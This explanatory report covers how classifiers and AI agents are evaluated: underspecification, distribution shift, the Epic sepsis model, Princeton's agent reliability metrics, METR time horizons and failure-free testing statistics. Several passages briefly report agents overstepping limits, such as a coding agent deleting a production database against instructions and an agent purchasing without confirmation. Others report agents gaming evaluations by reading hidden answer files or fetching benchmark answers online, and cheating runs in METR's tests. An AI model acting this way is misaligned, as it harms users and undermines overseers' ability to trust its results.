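The line describes models that differ widely in accuracy, but developers often must choose between models that are almost tied. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied such ties in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pre-trained on a much bigger dataset, varying only the random elements of fine-tuning.

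They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that an ordinary test set doesn't cover. Some used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruptions. Another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
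|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. On pixelated images, a copy one standard deviation above the average got 22% right, and a copy one standard deviation below got 17%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs correlated only weakly with accuracy on each type of image corruption, and every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

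D'Amour and colleagues attribute this spread to underspecification, which Corso and colleagues also cited to explain their weak correlations. The copies score effectively the same on an ordinary test, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. A larger test set of the same kind would make the scores more precise, but it still wouldn't contain the changes to the photographs that the copies respond to differently.

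D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. More early case counts wouldn't show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would. Similarly, a stress test provides information about a classifier that its accuracy on familiar data doesn't.

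These results are compatible with the line. Copies with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data sit at about the same point along it, so they would show little correlation even if the line were a good fit. The usefulness of a forecast depends on how far the copies scatter above and below the line. That scatter is at most half a percentage point for changed brightness and ObjectNet, which most buyers could accept, but it is large enough for pixelated images to affect the choice of model.

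Medical models that perform similarly on familiar data can also differ on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies with similar calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the fifth.

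A smaller experiment in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) used data from several sources whose mix of labels changes between training and use. Across five random seeds, accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data did not strongly predict the same measure after the shift. The strength of the shift was a much better predictor. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result favours testing a model at several strengths of shift over relying on its accuracy on familiar data.

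### Where the line breaks

The tumour slides from the first section are an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues still found high variability after averaging each model's results over ten training runs. Pre-training on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but didn't eliminate it.

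The researchers suspect that similar patches from the same slide or hospital contribute to the scatter. They simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered versions of a few images, and accuracy on new data became more variable. If the same thing happens with the tumour slides, part of the scatter comes from the small number of slides in the test, and testing on slides from more patients would reduce it.

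Spurious features are a more serious threat. They accompany the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes X-rays of collapsed lungs in which many patients already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on it will miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

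Such a shortcut can reverse the usual relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show collapsed lungs, 90% of those also show a tube, and none of the other X-rays do. A model that looks only for tubes is right 95% of the time. Another model examines the lung itself and is right 90% of the time everywhere. In an emergency department with the same share of collapsed lungs but no treated patients, and therefore no tubes, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 90%. A buyer who chose by accuracy on the hospital's X-rays would pick the worse model for the emergency department.

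Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. They warn that researchers who keep only the models most accurate on familiar data will discard the ones that do best on new data, and so never notice this pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

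### Whether a line is good news

Many benchmarks for distribution shift show a positive relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, but researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks are poor tests of whether a model relies on spurious features. They derive the conditions under which a shift would expose this reliance, and show that the relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the relationship. They recommend building benchmarks from events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI reports that they also advise favouring benchmarks without this relationship.

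That advice needs some care, because the absence of a line is not enough to make a benchmark useful. A benchmark that exposes shortcuts will lack a line, but a benchmark can also lack one because of the type of noise or, possibly, because its test images are too similar. And a benchmark with a line may still suit a company that expects only the shift it contains.

A second criticism is that averages can hide failures on new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which new images each of many models classified correctly, then searched for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They chose the images using some of the models and checked the result on others.

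For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 (77%). The extent of the problem depends heavily on the dataset. The largest group with a clear negative correlation covered about half of the comments in a dataset on toxic language, but only 6% of the images in a dataset that shifts from photographs and paintings to sketches.

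A relationship can be negative for 77% of the images and still be positive overall. Suppose that switching to a better model lowers accuracy from 80% to 79% on those images but raises it from 50% to 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises from 73% to 79%. The evidence is also limited because a correlation gives the direction of a change but not its size, so a strongly negative correlation could reflect a loss of one percentage point or of twenty.

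Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection that anyone who searches through enough images will find a group with the desired pattern. Randomly chosen groups kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so neither chance nor difficulty alone explains the reversal. The reversal also persisted, though at a different strength, when they chose the images with one family of model architectures and checked them with another.

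It is less clear that a hospital could recognise the affected patients, because one category of abnormality around the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays, only modestly more than the 61% in the full set. The study also counts any correlation above 0.3 as on the line, which corresponds to an R² of just 0.09. Even the correlation of 0.86 for chest X-rays corresponds to an R² of 0.74, well below the near-perfect fits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

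Another reply to the study is that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond that a model can exploit a link between, for example, occupation and gender, do well on average wherever that link persists, and still harm the people who don't fit it. The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A satellite-mapping company may care mainly about total errors, but a hospital can't offset worse care for one group of patients with better care for another.

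### One sepsis model, many hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a deployed product's performance can vary. It uses electronic health records to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Version 1 had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it applied the same formula everywhere. Yet *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

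Differences between hospitals may not explain the whole range. The model updates its estimate during a patient's stay, so a study that scores each patient by the highest estimate can get a different result from one that scores every estimate separately. Studies can also define sepsis differently. Even so, a hospital that relied on the best published figure could have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on its own patients.

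In November 2022, Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, which is a different type of model and is trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Local training probably explains some of the improvement, and the change in model type may have helped too. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the paper recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

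The study also found that a low share of alerts were correct, which can happen even with a good AUROC. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 80% of them and 20% of the others, it produces 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so only 17% of its alerts are correct.

A hospital could not have predicted version 1's accuracy from a line fitted at another hospital. Hospitals can differ from the development data in different ways, so the slope and offset may vary between them, and some hospitals may have no linear relationship.

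### When to rely on the line

Finding a line requires labelled data from the new setting. A hospital with such data could test the product directly, and usually should. The line is more useful when results exist for many earlier models but the newest one is not available for testing, or when a setting resembles others that researchers have already studied. Miller and colleagues found lines for whole groups of related shifts, so they consider it reasonable to expect one for a similar shift, but its slope and offset may differ. In an unmeasured setting, a line from a similar one is therefore better for ranking models than for predicting a specific accuracy.

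The models used to fit the line should also resemble the new model. They should have learned from similar data, and their accuracies need to cover a wide range that includes the new model's. For satellite images, models pre-trained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained from scratch, but for animal photographs they fell on a different one. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training also followed a different line. A line fitted to models trained from scratch may therefore not apply to a product built on a pre-trained model.

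*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes R² as the usual check on whether a line fits well enough for prediction. But R² tends to rise with the range of accuracies in the sample, so a line can have a high R² and still mispredict individual models' accuracy by several points. The largest error in percentage points is easier to compare with the error a buyer can tolerate. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as the re-creations of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, conventionally trained models stay within 1 point of the line. That would be accurate enough to choose between models at 80% and 90%, but not between two that differ by a few tenths of a point.

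Even a precise linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data applies only while the shift between the two stays similar and nobody attacks the system. If a model may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on a chest tube or a hospital's stain, the tester needs new data in which the shortcut no longer works. If errors could fall mainly on one group of patients, the tester should check the relationship within that group. If two candidates are nearly tied on familiar data, a stress test that reproduces the changes expected at the new site is a better way to choose between them.

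## Measures for AI agents

Unlike classifiers, which only return labels, AI agents take actions such as issuing refunds or deleting files. Developers usually summarise an agent's performance with one success rate, the share of benchmark tasks that it completes in a single run. This rate doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task, or on a differently worded version of it. It also gives serious failures the same weight as minor ones, such as misnaming a folder. Serious failures in 2025 included a Replit coding agent deleting a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator making a purchase without the user's confirmation.

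Researchers at Princeton University proposed a fuller set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked for properties that engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control all demand, and chose four: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Twelve metrics cover these properties, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

### Two agents with the same success rate

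Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds 80% of the time. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B has a 0.8 probability of solving any task on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. Running every task once would show little difference between them, but running each task five times would clearly show that only Agent B's results vary between attempts at the same task.

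| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Any-of-five success | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| All-of-five success | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| True outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Average outcome consistency measured from five runs | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Any-of-five success is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts, and all-of-five success is the share that it solves every time. For k attempts, researchers write these measures as pass@k and pass^k. Agent B's any-of-five success is 1 − 0.2⁵, and its all-of-five success is 0.8⁵. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes the tests should prefer B, since A will never solve two of the tasks. An airline that gives each customer one attempt would probably prefer A, because it can send the two kinds of request that A always gets wrong to human staff, whereas B fails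 one customer in five on every kind of request.

Outcome consistency puts this difference into one number. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task, then:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Consistency is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or never solves, and 0 for a task it solves half the time. With five runs, a task with four successes scores 0.36 and a task with three scores 0.04. The probability that two attempts at a task end the same way is (1 + consistency)/2, so agent A's attempts always agree and agent B's agree 68% of the time.

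Five runs per task make agent B look more consistent than it is. With K runs per task, the measured score exceeds the true one by an average of (1 − true score)/K. For agent B, whose true score is 0.36, that is 0.64/5, or about 0.13, so its measured score averages 0.488. The bias arises because a few runs may not reflect an agent's true success rate. For example, an agent that solves each task with a probability of 0.5 has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its measured score is always above 0. Twenty runs would lower agent B's average to 0.39. A tester can also correct for the bias by computing (K × measured score − 1)/(K − 1), which turns 0.488 back into 0.36. These calculations assume that the runs are independent.

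The Princeton researchers describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but outcome consistency partly depends on it. Consistency is lowest when an agent's failures are spread evenly over the tasks. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, that minimum is 0.36, which is agent B's score. The minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50% and 0.36 again at 20%, so an agent can raise its score by failing more consistently. The metric also records only success or failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question counts as perfectly consistent on that question.

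### Steps and costs

Two more consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes on different runs of the same task. The first compares the mix of actions and equals 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. The second compares the order of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, then divides that count by the length of the longer sequence.

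Suppose an airline agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy, verifies the customer's identity and pays the refund. On the next run, it verifies the customer's identity first and then does the rest in the same order. The mix of actions is identical, so the first metric is 1. Moving one step takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, in a sequence of four actions, so the second metric is 0.5. An auditor who wants proof that identity checks always come first needs the second metric.

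Resource consistency measures how much an agent's cost, time and number of tool calls vary. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean, then averages the results and takes e to the power of minus that average. If a task costs $2 on average with a standard deviation of $1, and the other resources vary by the same proportion, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. An agent with a low score might be too unpredictable for a company to budget for, even if it is accurate enough to use.

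### Robustness

The three robustness metrics use the same kind of ratio as the shift robustness score for classifiers, but with a cap:

robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions)

For fault robustness, the tester makes some of the agent's tools time out or return errors. For environment robustness, the tester changes the format of the tools' output but not the information in it, for example by reordering the fields or writing dates differently. For prompt robustness, the tester rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, such as by replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan".

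The cap biases the average ratio slightly downward, because random variation can push a ratio above or below 1 but the cap lowers only values above 1. An agent unaffected by a change will therefore average slightly less than 1. This matters most on small benchmarks. In a single pass over 26 tasks, one extra failure lowers accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

### Predictability

After the agent finishes a task, the tester asks it to rate its confidence that it succeeded. Two of the predictability metrics, calibration and discrimination, are already familiar from image classifiers: the first is 1 minus the expected calibration error, and the second is the AUROC of the confidence ratings. The third is the Brier score, which reflects both. If c is the agent's confidence on a task and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then:

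Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Statisticians usually report the average squared error, for which lower is better, but the Princeton researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, as with their other metrics.

Suppose two agents each solve eight of ten tasks. Agent A gives a confidence of 95% on the tasks it solves and 30% on the two it fails, while agent B gives 80% every time. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, and agent A has a calibration error of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. But agent A's ratings separate its successes from its failures perfectly, while agent B's are useless for deciding which results to check because they are all the same. Agent A also has the better Brier score, subtracted here from 1 so that higher is better, with 1 − (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30²) = 0.98 against 1 − (0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80²) = 0.84.

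The Brier score also depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it can improve its score without getting better at recognising its failures. Because the agent gives its confidence ratings after finishing a task, a company could use them to choose which tasks a person should review, but not to prevent a harmful action.

### Safety

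The safety metrics cover violations of rules that the tester sets in advance, such as "don't change a booking without the customer's agreement". Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity depends only on tasks with a violation, and each counts according to its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The metric is 1 minus the average of these weights. The combined score follows a standard formula for risk:

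safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 40 of 1,000 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 10 of 1,000 tasks also scores 0.99, since 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. A buyer would have good reason to treat these agents differently if the first sometimes skips a courtesy message and the second sometimes deletes customer records. Under these weights, a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, however much harm each causes.

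The Princeton researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. But their safety score is also an average, and it would give this agent 0.99. They also report the number of violations at each severity level, which is more informative.

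The overall score is the average of three numbers: the Brier score, the average of the three robustness metrics, and a consistency score in which outcomes, actions and resources each have a weight of one third. Outcome consistency therefore makes up one ninth of the total. If agents A and B differed only in outcome consistency, their overall scores would be just 0.07 apart.

### What the experiment found

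The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent plays a customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept the remaining 26.

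Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, partly because rounding differs with the load on the provider's servers. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, and the researchers injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. A language model checked the records of each run for violations.

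Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the period. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that the structure of customer service tasks makes consistent behaviour easier, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring.

Progress was uneven across the four properties. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed flat and fell for some of the newest models. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but in different orders, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges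 and refunds were still the most common violation.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers think this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. The formula also counts a model as consistent if it fails the same tasks every time, which could explain the results for some of the smaller models.

Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, consistency typically rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. If every model had almost always succeeded on easy tasks and almost always failed on hard ones, consistency would have been lowest on the medium tasks. Costs became less predictable on hard tasks for most models, partly because Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on them.

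### How well accuracy predicts the other scores

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May, so the results don't cover the strongest models now on sale. Readers can still use the page to check more directly how accuracy relates to the other scores.

| Score | Range across the 15 agents | Correlation with accuracy |
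|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.43–0.84 | 0.93 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.43 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76–0.96 | 0.12 |

Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and correlates strongly with the overall reliability score. Reliability can still have improved slowly, as was found, because a strong correlation shows only that two scores rise together, not how fast. But the two scores use different scales, so the claim that "reliability lags behind accuracy" is hard to interpret quantitatively. Fault robustness is already close to its maximum for most agents, so improving it further would raise the overall score only slightly.

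The individual scores are more useful to a buyer. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard is right 80% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, which is barely better than guessing and the same as that of an agent that is right 28% of the time. Accuracy is almost unrelated to how well an agent handles rewording. Fifteen agents are too few to estimate the weaker correlations precisely, but they are enough to show that an accurate agent can still do poorly on these measures.

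Outcome consistency is highest for the most and least accurate agents, as its formula would suggest. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, the least accurate scores 0.80, and the ten in between score lower. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50% accuracy. Correcting for the five-run bias reduces the highest score from 0.87 to about 0.84, which means that repeating a task would change that agent's outcome about 8% of the time. The lowest-scoring agent's outcome would change about 28% of the time.

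The leaderboard also shows that, for nine of the 15 agents, tasks with a violation have an average severity above 0.5, the weight for a medium violation. This complicates the Princeton researchers' finding that most violations are low to moderate in severity. Severe violations are rare mainly because the agents commit few violations of any kind.

### Weak points in the measurements

Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look unreliable. If an agent solves a task correctly and reports high confidence, but the answer key is wrong, the scoring software records an overconfident failure. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability and safety scores for almost every model. Consistency and robustness scores didn't improve reliably, perhaps because the same wrong answer key applies to every run.

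The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it, can cause similar problems. Princeton's tracker describes three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers in earlier versions of the experiment. The answers were in a folder that the agents could open, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers have closed all three routes. They also added a missing component, without which agents had failed every task involving an Excel file. A fault like that lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency, since the agent fails those tasks every time.

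Each benchmark used a single scaffold, so the scores apply to the model and scaffold together. The researchers acknowledge that a different scaffold could produce a very different profile, and they plan to test widely used coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. A company that builds its own scaffold can't assume that the published scores apply to its product. Running the agents at zero temperature may also have made some look more consistent than they would be at the temperature that gives them the best accuracy.

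Using a language model as a judge adds uncertainty to the safety scores in particular. A judge that misses some violations makes every agent look safer, and one that detects some types of violation better than others can change how the agents rank. The researchers list safety metrics checked by people as future work.

An early version of the paper also had a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency, and Princeton's *Methodology* still showed the old formula in March 2026. That formula divided an estimate of the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the ratio from 1. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 whenever the outcomes differ, so the formula gave −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Four successes in five therefore scored the same as three in five. In effect, the formula measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. For agent B, that share averages 0.33,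 which happens to be closer to the true consistency of 0.36 than the corrected formula's 0.49. Scores from the early and final versions aren't comparable.

The paper and the methodology page also differ in smaller ways. When a success and a failure have the same confidence rating, the paper's formula for discrimination gives no credit, while the methodology page's formula gives half. An agent that always gives the same rating would therefore score 0 under the paper's formula and 0.5 under the methodology page's. The paper describes resource consistency as covering only successful runs, while the methodology page includes all runs. Anyone who wants to compare a new agent with the published scores should therefore use the project's code rather than rebuild the metrics from the text.

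None of the twelve metrics gives the probability that an agent will work without failure for a stated period. The Princeton researchers explain that this probability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, none of which exist for agents in general. They regard their metrics as a working substitute until somebody develops the formal theory. A company could specify all three for a single product with a narrow job, such as processing refunds for one airline.

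### Whether reliability needs its own metrics

One objection to the approach is that better models will make it unnecessary, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can accurately report full confidence every time. The researchers accept this for perfect agents but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers will keep building harder benchmarks. At any success rate below 100%, agents A and B can have the same accuracy but need different safeguards.

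The leaderboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with the overall reliability score, so a buyer who already knows the accuracy of several agents gains little from that score. But the objection fails for discrimination and prompt robustness, which accuracy predicts poorly. A company can also act on these two properties by deciding which results to check and how much freedom to give users in wording their requests.

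Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone using an agent to brainstorm wouldn't want the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would get around the problem. The researchers agree, and advise users to drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their goals. This is reasonable, but it means that the leaderboard ranking, which weights the metrics equally, suits only users who want that weighting.

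### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The required success rate can also change how capable a model appears. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to this human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it gives 80%. Both horizons refer to how long the task takes a human expert, not how long an agent can work by itself.

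Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
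| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, which means the curve predicts that it will fail half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. To expect four successes in five, a manager would have to limit it to tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

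The two thresholds also rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve is flatter. If t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon, METR's type of curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons in the table imply an s of about 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting curves predict that Gemini succeeds more often than Claude on 15-minute tasks (96% versus 91%) but less often on 12-hour tasks (35% versus 50%). However, the confidence intervals for the 80% horizons overlap widely, so Gemini's lead on short tasks may be due to chance.

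For many uses, even an 80% success rate is far too low. The same curves reach 99% at about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 3 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these figures depend on the curves' shape far from the tasks that determine the fit. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because an accurate estimate would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

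The longest horizons are the least certain. The suite had 228 tasks when METR (2026) expanded it in January, but only 31 were at least 8 hours long, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, which applies to the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people's failed attempts at the tasks, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more robust than any one model's value.

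How testers score cheating can affect the estimate much more than any of these uncertainties. According to Metavert, METR estimated a 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours when counting runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when excluding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results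 useful.

A time horizon also doesn't show whether a model resembles agent A or agent B. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks is therefore at least 0.67, even though its success rate is near 50%. Much of its unreliability comes from particular tasks that it can't do, and a company could try to identify these in advance.

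One option is to measure an agent's success rate separately for each type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of task, the success rate was 79% for monitoring model training, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

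## How much failure-free testing a failure-rate claim needs

A claim such as "this software misses fewer than 1 tumour in 200" sets an upper limit on a failure rate. If a system has passed every test so far, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate compatible with that record. Reversing the calculation gives the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim. That number is manageable for many products but impossibly large for systems that must almost never fail.

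### The rule of three

Suppose every test has the same probability p of failure, and no result affects another. The probability that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. The tumour claim needs 598 slides that contain tumours, with no misses. Slides of healthy tissue don't count because they have no tumour to miss.

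One failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. One miss in 300 slides therefore gives a bound of 1.6%, and a tester who allows for one miss needs about 470 slides to claim 1%. The tester should choose the number of slides and allowed misses in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives an unreliable system several chances to pass.

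Even a system that meets the claimed failure rate can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 300, a third of the claimed 1%, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence in a failure-rate bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

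For a claim of one failure per billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel about 342 years.

### The impossibility arguments of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA for aircraft-control software. They considered a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies.

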